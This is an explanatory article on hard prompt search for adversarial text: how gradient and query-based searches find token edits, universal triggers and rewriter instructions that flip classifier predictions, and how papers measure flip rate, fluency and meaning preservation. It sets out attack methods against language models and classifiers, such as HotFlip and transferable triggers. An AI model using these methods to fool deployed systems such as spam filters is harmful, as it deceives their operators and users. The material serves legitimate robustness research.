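# Hard Prompt Search for Adversarial Text: Methods and Trade-offs

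## Hard prompts, victim models and the search problem

A small change to a language model's input can change its answer even when a human reader sees no reason for it. Hard prompt search is a family of methods that automatically look for changes that move the model under attack, called the victim model, towards a wrong answer. The methods use only real vocabulary items, so anyone could type the resulting text. Researchers use them to measure how robust classifiers, question-answering systems and translation systems are, but a spammer could also use them against an email filter.

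A short film review might read, "The film starts slowly, but the acting is superb and the ending moved me." Any reader or competent sentiment classifier would label it positive. An attacker wants the classifier to label it negative while readers still call it positive.

### From text to a loss

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the units of the model's vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens. Rare or oddly spelt words are split into several tokens, in extreme cases single characters or bytes, as the course notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705* explain. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The model in Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* has 50,257 tokens, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. Searching for text is difficult largely because almost none of the infinitely many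 points between two embeddings, such as those of "superb" and "excellent", belongs to a token.

At its output, the model produces logits, which are raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary or, in a classifier, one for each label. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) with a four-word vocabulary, logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A general language model can use these probabilities to classify sentiment. The user asks it to complete a statement about the sentiment of a sentence and compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token.

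Suppose the victim model gives the film review a logit of 2 for "positive" and −1 for "negative". The softmax turns this gap of 3 into a probability of about 95% for "positive".

A loss measures how far a model's output is from a desired answer. The common cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of that answer. For the film review, it is about 0.05 if the desired answer is "positive" and about 3.05 if it is "negative". The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight grows, and training uses it to move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient for the input embeddings. The result is a direction in which moving the vector for "superb" would make "negative" more likely. However, a small step in that direction almost always ends at a point that is not the embedding of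 any token.

### Hard and soft prompts

A soft prompt uses those points. It is a sequence of continuous vectors that is fed to the model in place of token embeddings and need not match any text. A hard prompt consists of real tokens. Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) explain in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* that powerful optimisers can find soft prompts directly, but people cannot easily interpret the vectors, reuse them on another model or enter them into a text interface.

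The last two limits follow from how the models work. A text interface accepts characters, which the service's own tokenizer and embedding table turn into vectors, so an outside user cannot insert a vector directly. Another model's embeddings may have a different length, and even if the lengths match, the same numbers would mean something else in that model. Text carries over between models because each one converts it into its own vectors. Some interfaces do accept embeddings. According to *prompt embeds*, a documentation page for the model-serving software vLLM, a server accepts them as input if its operator sets a flag. This helps people who run the model themselves, but few outside users will have access to a server with the flag set.

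Projection turns a soft prompt into a hard one by replacing each vector with the nearest token embedding. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which projecting a well-trained soft prompt made it perform much worse. A search for text therefore has to take the vocabulary into account while it runs.

Even when a search picks real tokens, the victim may receive different ones, because the tokenizer can split the written-out text differently. In an example from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021), a search picks the tokens "jui-" and "cy", which spell "juicy". The tokenizer splits that word into "juic-" and "y", so the victim receives tokens that the search never tested. Guo and colleagues put the rate of this error at around 2% and computed their results after re-tokenising the text.

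### When a changed answer is an error

An adversarial example is a modified version of an input that the victim model labels correctly. The modified text is so close to the original that a typical human would still give the right label, but the victim gives a different one. Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" may well flip the victim's answer, but the result is not an adversarial example because a reader's answer would change too. Guo and colleagues point out that even a one-token edit, inserting "not", can reverse the meaning of a whole sentence.

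Most authors require more than an unchanged label. *TextDecepter* (2020) requires that the new text be grammatical, look natural and, to human judges, mean the same as the original. These requirements conflict with the attack's goal. In *R&R*, Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021) object that existing methods choose each change for how well it misleads the classifier, and that the resulting texts fall short in fluency and similarity to the original.

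### Changing the input, adding a trigger or instructing a rewriter

The most direct method edits the input, for instance by replacing "superb" with "terrific" in a film review. Every edit carries a small risk of changing the meaning. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) distinguishes such local edits from content injection, which inserts new text.

A trigger is a short sequence added to a text without changing the original words. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for triggers that work on any input from a dataset. Adding three words to the start of film reviews cut a sentiment model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The search required the model's gradients, but anyone can paste the finished trigger into a new review, and triggers also worked on models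 not used in the search.

Whether the correct answer stays the same depends on the words in the trigger. Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words because praise or abuse would add an opinion to the review. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) applies a similar rule to attacks on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Its suffixes have at most 32 tokens and may not name the subject of the question. If the question is whether a news text concerns sport, for example, the forbidden words include "team" and "league". This works well for topics but is harder to do for entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Wallace and colleagues found single-word triggers that cut a model's accuracy on true entailments from about 90% to under 1%. Several of these words are negative, however, and a negative word at the start of a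 sentence can change what the sentence asserts, so some of those flips may not be valid.

The search can also work on an instruction that tells another language model to rewrite the input. Jurafsky and Martin quote a harmless example, which tells a model to correct the grammar of any text while preserving the original meaning. An attacker can vary the wording of such an instruction, let the rewriting model apply it to the film review, and send only the rewritten review to the victim. The hard prompt is then the instruction, which the victim never receives. The rewritten text is likely to be fluent, because a language model produced it, but the attacker controls its words only indirectly and its meaning can drift. In *TROPT*, an open-source toolkit for text optimisation, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) note that when a language model proposes the inputs, the search is also limited to what that model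 would generate.

### The search as a minimisation problem

Here x is the original text, y is its correct label, z is the tokens the search chooses, and x′ is the text the victim model receives. When the attacker edits the input, x′ is z. With a trigger, x′ is z joined to x, and with an instruction, x′ is what the rewriting model produces from z and x. In each case, the attacker seeks an x′ with a low attack loss, which falls as the victim comes closer to a wrong answer.

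Simply recording whether the victim errs would make a poor loss, because nearly every candidate would score the same and the search could not tell a near miss from a hopeless one. Guo and colleagues use the margin loss, which earlier researchers had used in attacks on image classifiers:

ℓ(x′, y) = max( s(y) − s(k) + κ, 0 )

Here s(y) is the victim's logit for the right label, s(k) is the highest logit among the wrong labels, and κ is the positive margin. For the film review with κ = 3, the loss starts at 2 − (−1) + 3 = 6. If a rewording brings the logits to −0.5 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative", the victim predicts "negative", but the loss is still 2. It reaches zero only when the wrong label leads by 3, which with two labels gives the wrong label a probability of about 95%. The larger lead helps when the search optimises an approximation of the real text, or when the text must later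 mislead a different model, because the text can lose some of that lead and still succeed. Guo and colleagues tried margins of 3, 5 and 10 and chose among them using held-out data.

On its own, a low loss is easy to reach: "a dreadful film" would do it. The problem needs a term for closeness to the original, and one way to include it is a hard limit:

minimise ℓ(x′, y) subject to ρ(x, x′) ≤ ε

The function ρ measures the distance between the two texts, and ε is the largest distance allowed. If ρ counts changed words and ε is 2, the search can change at most two words of the review. For images, the distance between pixel values works reasonably well as ρ. Text has no equally good measure, as the example of "not" shows, so a candidate can satisfy the limit and still be an invalid flip.

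The alternative is a weighted penalty:

minimise ℓ(x′, y) + λ · ρ(x, x′)

The weight λ controls how much distance adds to the total, which the search minimizes. Suppose one candidate has a loss of 0 at distance 0.3 and another has a loss of 1 at distance 0.1. With κ = 3, both flip the victim's prediction. At λ = 2 the totals are 0.6 and 1.2, so the search selects the first candidate. At λ = 10 they are 3 and 2, so it selects the second. This form suits gradient methods if ρ is smooth, but it does not cap the distance, and the attacker has to find a workable λ by trial.

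The objective and constraints vary with the attack. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) starts from a text that the victim model already misclassifies, then maximises its similarity to the original while keeping it misclassified. For a trigger that must work on many inputs, the search minimises the loss summed over a set of examples, and restrictions on the trigger's length or vocabulary replace the distance limit.

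### Why the attacker cannot try everything

Ten positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allow 32,000¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁴⁵, which is too many for any computer to test. Changing a single position in a given sequence still leaves about 320,000 candidates. Liu and colleagues needed about two minutes for 2,000 queries to Jev, which is fast for a commercial model, and at that rate testing all 320,000 would take more than five hours. Search methods differ mainly in how they choose the few candidates to test.

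A simple strategy is greedy search, which repeatedly makes the single change that helps most and keeps it. This has a theoretical guarantee when adding a change never hurts the attack and each change helps less as others accumulate. The second condition is called submodularity. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, proved that it holds for some neural text classifiers under simplifying assumptions.

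The result does not extend to every victim. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and gives a counterexample from BERT, a widely used language model, on film reviews. One change added 0.0024 to the attack's score when combined with a small set of other changes, but 0.0281 when combined with a larger set that included the small one. A greedy search could pass over such a change early on, when it adds little to the score. The counterexample removes the guarantee for greedy search, though it does not show that greedy search performs badly in practice.

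### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access can read the victim's weights and compute gradients. One backward pass gives information about every position in the text.

Score access means the attacker sees probabilities or a loss value but no gradients. Jev, for example, returns a probability for each answer but doesn't reveal its weights, logits or tokenizer. If a synonym lowers the probability of "positive" for the film review from 95% to 80%, the attacker knows to keep the synonym.

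With label-only access, the victim returns "positive" both times, and the synonym appears to have had no effect. The attacker learns something only when an edit changes the label. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024) reports a success rate for its probability-based attack about 15% better than that of the best label-only attack. The two attacks also differ in method, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much access to scores helps.

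Providers can easily withhold scores, as *TextDecepter* points out, and some do. A post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed* quotes the error that many GPT-5-series models return when a user requests token probabilities: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". An attacker without scores can still run a white-box search on a surrogate, a model of their own that does the same task, and try the resulting texts on the victim.

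The word "hard" has three unrelated uses in this literature. In "hard prompt", it means that the prompt consists of real tokens rather than free vectors. In "hard-label attack", it means that the victim returns only a label, without probabilities. *Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) uses "hard black-box" for an attacker who receives no output from the victim. It trains a surrogate on different data for the same task, uses it to generate one adversarial text, and makes a single attempt. A hard-label attack also produces hard prompts, but it may send the victim thousands of queries.

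## Measuring flip rate, fluency and similarity

Papers on adversarial text usually report how often an attack changes the victim model's answer, how natural the new text reads and how close it stays to the original. A program can compute all three, but none of them measures whether a reader would still give the original answer, which is what most disputes about published attacks concern.

### Flip rate and adversarial accuracy

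Suppose a sentiment classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly, and an attack changes its answer on 63 of those 90. The flip rate is 63/90, or 70%. This excludes the ten reviews that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Adversarial accuracy is the share of all 100 reviews that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack, which is 27%. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) calls this after-attack accuracy.

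Flip rate and adversarial accuracy can rank victim classifiers differently. Suppose an attack on 100 examples flips 63 of one classifier's 90 correct answers and 36 of a weaker classifier's 60. The weaker classifier looks more robust by flip rate (60% against 70%), but its adversarial accuracy is lower (24% against 27%). A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy before the attack.

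Suppose readers find that 20 of the 63 flipped reviews deserve the new label, perhaps because the attack replaced praise with a complaint. The classifier is right about those 20, so only 43 flips are valid, which is 48% of the 90 reviews. Human studies often report validity as a share of the flips instead, which here is 43/63, or 68%. Multiplying that share by the flip rate gives the 48%.

### Perplexity

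Perplexity is the usual estimate of fluency. A separate language model reads the text from left to right and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens t₁ to tₙ, the perplexity is:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.05, their product is 0.0005. The perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.0005, or about 6.7. Giving every token a probability of 15% would produce the same perplexity. Lower values mean more predictable text.

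One unlikely token can dominate the perplexity of a short text. If the last token's probability were 0.0005 instead of 0.05, the perplexity would rise from 6.7 to about 21. In a text of 40 tokens, the same change would raise perplexity by only 12%. Perplexity also depends on the scoring model, so values from two papers are comparable only if both used the same model on similar texts.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the single-character attack Charmer, raises a more basic objection to perplexity. It reports perplexities for three short sentences from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. "This film is good" scored 136.60, "This film is bad" scored 237.38, and "This film is goodd", with a harmless typo, scored 1,044.97. An attacker who chose between the two changed sentences by perplexity would take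 the one that reverses the meaning. The paper therefore warns against using perplexity to judge whether a change is imperceptible. Charmer itself produces typos, so its creators have a stake in this argument, but the example is still valid. The typo raises perplexity because "goodd" looks wrong, as a reader would also notice, but perplexity is computed without the original sentence and so cannot measure whether "bad" contradicts it.

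Other fluency measures have their own blind spots. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, first tried a BERT model trained to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. It rated jumbles of words as very acceptable. They then turned to the probability that XLNet, another language model, gives to the whole sentence s:

acceptability = log P(s) / ((5 + |s|) / 6)^0.8

The divisor, in which |s| is the sentence's length, reduces the penalty on long sentences. Xu and colleagues report the difference between the new text's score and the original's. Doing the same for perplexity is sensible, since many genuine reviews are clumsily written.

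### Similarity of embeddings

Most papers estimate similarity with a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole text into one vector. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| · |b|)

For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and the product of the lengths is 5 × 5 = 25, so the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Real sentence embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and attack papers often compute them with the Universal Sentence Encoder.

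Attacks also use the measure as a filter during the search, discarding any candidate whose similarity falls below a threshold. The score depends on how much of the text is encoded. Chiang and Lee (2022) point out in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* that most attacks of this kind encode only a window around the changed word, typically seven words on either side. Others encode the full text, so one bad replacement in a long review has little effect on the vector.

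Many attacks apply a second filter, which compares the embeddings of the original word and its replacement. Ordinary word embeddings place words that occur in similar contexts close together, including antonyms such as "good" and "bad". Attacks therefore often use counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Even so, Chiang and Lee found that neither the word filter nor the sentence filter reliably excludes replacements that change the meaning.

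BERTScore compares texts token by token. A model such as BERT first gives each token an embedding that depends on the words around it. Each token of the original is then paired with the most similar token of the new text, and the average of these cosine similarities is the recall R. Pairing in the other direction gives the precision P. The score combines them:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

With P = 0.9 and R = 0.8, F is about 0.85. BERTScore suits paraphrases because it can match synonyms even when they appear in different positions. For the same reason, it can score a sentence too highly when the words stay the same but their roles change. For example, "The critic praised the director" and "The director praised the critic" contain the same five words, so each word has an obvious match.

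### Edit distance and perturbation rate

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. In an example from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, "Hello" is one character edit away from "Helo" and two away from "Haloo". For attacks that replace whole words, papers usually report the perturbation rate, the percentage of words changed.

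These measures are exact, but they reflect meaning poorly. Changing "good" to "goodd" takes one character edit and changing it to "bad" takes three, but each counts as one word replacement. A faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word. BLEU, a measure of word overlap developed for machine translation, has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues found high BLEU scores for an attack whose outputs people considered poor paraphrases.

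A single negation can reverse a sentence's meaning and still pass all of these checks. Inserting "not" after "would" in "I would recommend this film to anyone who likes a slow and thoughtful story" adds one word to fourteen. The new sentence is ordinary English, so its perplexity should change little. As a rough measure of similarity, we can represent each sentence by a vector that has a 1 for every word it contains. The two vectors share fourteen words, so their cosine similarity is 14/√(14 × 15), or about 0.97. A trained encoder uses context, so its vector may change more when "not" is added, but it still has to represent the film, the audience and the story, which stay the same.

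### Counterfactuals, where the label should change

Research on counterfactuals provides evidence from real encoders. A counterfactual is a minimal edit that changes a classifier's label. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "This movie is great" and "This movie is boring". People use such pairs to explain what a classifier responds to, or add them to its training data. A counterfactual used as training data must also change the correct label, unlike an adversarial example. Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" in a film review therefore makes a good counterfactual but fails as an attack.

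Both fields nevertheless report flip rate, similarity and perplexity. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, present iFlip, in which a language model edits a text, receives feedback and tries again until a classifier predicts the target label. They measure the result with GPT-2 perplexity, the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings and a label flip rate:

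LFR = (1/N) · Σ 1[ M(xᵢ) ≠ M(x̃ᵢ) ]

Here M(xᵢ) is the classifier's prediction for the original text and M(x̃ᵢ) is its prediction for the edited text. The bracket is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 otherwise. N is the number of inputs, including those the classifier misclassified before any edits. In the example of 100 reviews, the 63 flips would give a rate of 63% instead of 70%, plus one percentage point for each of the ten initially misclassified reviews whose prediction also changed.

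A similarity of 0.9 to the original text is weak evidence that an attack has preserved the correct label, because edits meant to change the label can score about as high. Two examples are edits meant to turn praise into criticism in film reviews and entailment into contradiction in sentence pairs. In one experiment on film reviews, the language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote the edits using feedback in plain language. Its edits changed the classifier's prediction in 99.6% of cases and had an average similarity of 0.895 to the originals. On the sentence pairs, a smaller model's edits to the second sentence changed 75.4% of predictions, with a similarity of 0.906. Some of these edits may have changed the prediction without changing the correct label.

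### How the choice of judge changes the result

A classifier's prediction can't show whether the correct label has changed, and human readers are expensive, so researchers often use another model to label the text. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the result depends on the choice of that model. Five language models used two methods to write counterfactuals for news topics, film-review sentiment and entailment. Fifteen judge models then labelled the counterfactuals. For comparison, 90 native English speakers labelled the counterfactuals for 45 texts from each dataset, with at least two people per counterfactual.

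Even the best judges differed from people by 22.78 percentage points on average. For news counterfactuals by Qwen2.5-7B with one of the methods, people put the flip rate at 80%, while seven judges put it between about 31% and 62%. For sentiment, the judges' rates were higher than the human rate, at 84% to 88% compared with 62%. These figures assume that the published differences are the human rate minus the judge's rate. The paper describes the reverse subtraction, which would put some rates above 100%.

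Judges from a different model family than the generator, with no fine-tuning on the dataset, came closest to the human labels most often. Fine-tuned judges from a different family classified the original datasets best but agreed poorly with people on the edited texts. Fine-tuning may have taught them shortcuts that work on typical examples but fail on partly edited ones.

The human labels are also imperfect. Annotators agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet the human flip rate for entailment was exactly 100% for all ten combinations of generator and method, which is surprisingly uniform.

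Attack papers have begun to use models such as GPT-4o for the opposite check, that the correct label has stayed the same. A judge that misses real label changes, as these did on news topics, would overstate an attack's valid flip rate, while one that reports changes where people see none would understate it.

### What readers think of published attacks

Early attack papers rarely tested their outputs on more than a few people. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is the largest such study discussed here, with 378 adult participants. It ran nine word-replacement attacks at default settings on sentiment classifiers for film and service reviews. In the first part of the questionnaire, each participant saw five altered and five original texts in random order, gave each a sentiment label and said whether a computer had altered it.

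Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts. The paper's introduction emphasises the other 28%, but participants also mislabelled about 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for roughly 17 percentage points of the error rate.

Attacks varied widely around this average. Participants labelled 85.9% of texts correctly for TextFooler, which picks replacements from counter-fitted embeddings, and this was not significantly different from the originals. For BAE and CLARE, the figure was 55.4%, close to chance. Both use a masked language model, which is trained to fill gaps in a text, to find words that fit the context. These words can reverse the meaning: "terrible" fits the gap in "The acting was ___" as well as "superb" does. They also tend to read naturally. Participants suspected that 50.6% of BAE's texts were computer-altered, against 61.5% of TextFooler's. At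 least on short reviews, an attack can do well on both measures: FGA, which evolves a population of candidate texts, had 84.2% correct labels and 46.5% of its texts suspected.

Across all nine attacks, participants suspected 60.33% of the altered texts, compared with 21.43% of the originals. Replacing more words made a text more suspicious and less clear, but had no measurable effect on whether people labeled it correctly. The last result is a problem for attacks that cap the perturbation rate to keep the label intact. The study covers only English sentiment texts of up to 50 words, so results may differ for longer texts or other tasks.

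A smaller check in *Double Perturbation* (2021) found a similar figure for validity. The method first changes a review into a nearby text, then looks for a synonym swap that changes the prediction on that text. Annotators examined 100 successful attacks and judged that the swap preserved the sentiment in 71% of the nearby texts. It did so in only 85% of the original reviews, so some supposed synonyms alter the sentiment even in unmodified reviews.

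### Meaning and grammar

A review can keep its sentiment but lose much of its meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues also showed participants the original and altered texts side by side. On a scale from 1 to 4, TextFooler scored only 2.47 for preserving meaning, although most of its texts kept the right label.

Morris and colleagues found the same problem earlier. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning of a passage, not whether the two versions were similar, because people may call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if one contradicts the other. Answers ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and they set 4 as the standard. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack, another synonym attack, averaged 2.70. In a separate test on single sentences from film reviews, judges could tell TextFooler's texts from real ones 69.2% of the time,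 compared with 50% for guessing.

The study then used human ratings to find stricter thresholds. Its version of TextFooler requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words, up from 0.5, and at least 0.98 between sentence embeddings. It also rejects any change that adds an error according to the grammar checker LanguageTool. The search method is the same. The table shows the flip rates against BERT classifiers and, where the study collected them, the average meaning ratings.

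| Dataset | Flip rate, original limits | Flip rate, stricter limits | Meaning rating, original → stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 → 4.06 |
| Yelp (service reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 → 3.94 |
| MR (film-review sentences) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 → 4.18 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated |
| MNLI (entailment) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated |

The word-similarity limit caused most of the drop in flip rate. Without it, the rate returned to between 52.9% and 87.1%. The share of texts with a valid flip may be higher than the 5% to 15% found with the filters, because a threshold of 0.98 probably also discards many harmless changes. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, most of TextFooler's original outputs kept their sentiment. The low figures apply to an attacker who must preserve the whole meaning and the grammar, as judged by these filters.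 An attacker who only needs to preserve the label can use a wider range of changes.

The same experiments show that the effect of loose limits can be mistaken for a better search. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often on film-review sentences, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. It also needed far more queries, about 4,400 per text under the strict limits compared with 27 for TextFooler's.

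To find the source of the problem, Chiang and Lee examined the replacement words in 4,140 adversarial news texts made by PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS pools them. For example, in "I highly recommend it", "commend" would fit, but "urge" belongs to a different sense of "recommend". Of 26,600 replacements, only about 20% matched the sense of the original word, and 75% came from another sense.

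Methods without a dictionary did no better by this standard. On average, only 0.22 of 30 candidates from counter-fitted embeddings were synonyms in the right sense, and 0.08 of 30 from BERT's gap-filling. These counts are strict, because an automatic tool assigned the senses and a word can be an acceptable replacement without being a WordNet synonym. A word with the wrong sense may also leave the topic of a news story clear. Even so, the counts show that the term "synonym substitution" overstates how close the replacements are in meaning.

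Researchers disagree about whether software can check grammar. Morris and colleagues prefer an automatic checker because grammar follows rules. One such checker, LanguageTool, found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. But Chiang and Lee report that LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants saw new errors in 40.6% of altered texts, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. Passing the checker is therefore only weak evidence that readers will find no mistakes.

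### Evaluation frameworks

Xu and colleagues proposed four criteria for adversarial text: it should fool the classifier, resemble the original, read fluently and keep its true label. They measure the first three automatically but insist on human judgement for the label. They also compare attacks at similar levels of classifier accuracy, since an attack that flips few answers can more easily keep its texts fluent and close to the originals.

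This comparison separated the six attacks much more clearly than flip rates would have. On short Yelp reviews, TextFooler lowered one classifier's accuracy to 73.6% with an average cosine similarity of 0.84. FGM, which shifts word embeddings along the gradient and then picks the nearest words, lowered it to 72.7%, but its similarity was −0.34 and its outputs were mostly jumbles of words.

In the human evaluation, crowd workers judged 50 texts for each attack and accuracy level, after correctly answering at least eight of ten control questions. Their judgments generally agreed with the embedding similarity and the fluency score about which attacks were better. The authors also concluded that some of the success of every attack the workers judged came from actually reversing the text's sentiment. The agreement between workers and automatic measures is compatible with the failures Chiang and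 Lee describe, because an average over many texts can rank attacks correctly even if the same measure is unreliable for filtering individual texts.

In the benchmark *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), Wang, Xu and colleagues extended the human checks beyond sentiment to entailment, duplicate questions and matching questions with answers. They applied 14 attack methods and kept only texts that also fooled two other models. They then dropped word-level changes that affected more than 15% of the words, and used BERTScore to select the closest paraphrases. Five annotators labelled each remaining text, and at least four had to choose the original label.

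The paper reports that only around 10% of the generated examples met this last standard. The other 90% include ambiguous texts as well as clearly invalid ones, since a three-to-two split is enough to exclude a text. Dyrmishi and colleagues reported a much higher figure, 72%, but they counted individual answers on sentiment alone, which is an easier test.

Models still did badly on the texts that passed. ELECTRA, a strong language model of the time, scored 93.16 on the original tasks and 41.69 on the adversarial versions. This drop is not a flip rate for any attack, because the benchmark deliberately collects examples that had already fooled similar models and includes some written by people. It does show that many real errors remain after invalid examples are removed.

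## Replacing tokens with the help of gradients

With white-box access, an attacker can estimate the effect of every possible single-token swap by running the victim model once forward and once backward. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used these estimates to decide which characters of a news text to change. Later methods use them only to shortlist swaps, and spend most of their computation testing the shortlisted ones.

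### Estimating the effect of a swap

Let e be the embedding of the current token, e′ the embedding of a candidate and g the gradient of the attack loss at e. Then:

change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · g

This is a first-order approximation: it assumes that the loss keeps the same slope all the way from e to e′.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the current token lies at (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, −1). Swapping in a token at (0, 1) is a move of (−1, 1), so the estimated change in loss is −1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = −1.5. Swapping in a token at (2, 1) is a move of (1, 1), so the estimate is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The attacker wants a low loss, so the token at (0, 1) is the better choice. HotFlip uses the same formula but selects the largest positive estimate, because it is meant to raise the loss of the correct answer.

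The forward pass computes the loss, and the backward pass computes the gradient at every position. Estimating how a swap would change the loss then takes only one dot product. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that estimating all swaps at all positions takes no more computation than computing the model's logits. Measuring the changes exactly would take one forward pass per swap.

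Many papers describe the same calculation with one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector has a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The gradient with respect to this vector has an entry for each token, equal to the dot product of that token's embedding with g. In the example, the entries are 0.5 for the current token, −1 for the token at (0, 1) and 0 for the token at (2, 1). Subtracting the current token's 0.5 from the other two entries gives −1.5 and −0.5, as before. A method that compares candidates for a single position can skip this subtraction, because it doesn't affect their order.

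### Why the true loss must be checked

The slope of the loss can change between two tokens. Suppose the exact change in loss for a move of (a, b) is 0.5a − b + 0.5(a − b)². The squared term is negligible for tiny moves, so the gradient at the start is still (0.5, −1). But for the move from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the squared term adds 2, and the loss rises by 0.5 instead of falling by 1.5. For the move from (1, 0) to (2, 1), it adds nothing, and the loss falls by 0.5 as estimated, so choosing the token with the larger estimated fall would make the attack worse.

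Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, measured how large such errors are. In every word of a set of German sentences, they made the one-character change with the best estimate, then compared the estimated rise in loss with the true one. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.61. The estimates are therefore useful for ranking changes but unreliable for any single change.

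*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested the estimates on the language model Gemma 2 2B. It searched for text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of the model rather than text that causes errors, but the search uses the same formula. Among tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary, those with better estimates improved the prompt more often. Among the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates, higher-ranked tokens were hardly more likely to improve the prompt, although the largest improvements clustered near the top. The estimates are therefore good enough to produce a shortlist, but not to pick the best token on it. They also undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

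### HotFlip's character flips

HotFlip first attacked a classifier that reads news stories character by character and sorts them into four topics. The attack can replace, insert or delete characters. It treats an insertion as a series of replacements, since every later character in the word moves one place to the right. To preserve the meaning, it rejects any change that produces a word in the vocabulary.

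One change is often not enough, so HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps the b most promising versions of the text at each step. It scores each version by adding up the estimates for the changes so far. With b = 10 and 20 changes, this takes about 200 forward and 200 backward passes. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, computing the exact loss of every option would take 10 × 20 × 200 × 70 = 2.8 million forward passes. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou got better results in their later work on translation by adding the true loss so far to the estimate for the next change.

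The attack could change up to 10% of a story's characters. It flipped more than 90% of predictions, even counting only flips where the classifier gave the wrong topic a probability of at least 90%. When the required probability was 50%, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. In a story about a township's 100th birthday, changing the last letter of "mood" switched the prediction from "World" to "Science/Technology", which the classifier gave a probability of 95%.

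These flips were mostly valid. Crowd workers sorted 600 stories, half altered, and their median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that word replacements in reviews lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points, though the tasks differ.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also used HotFlip for adversarial training, which adds attacked texts to the data during training. They compared it with two other ways of altering the training texts, then attacked the resulting models with character replacements.

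| Training method | Error on unaltered text | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise added to embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

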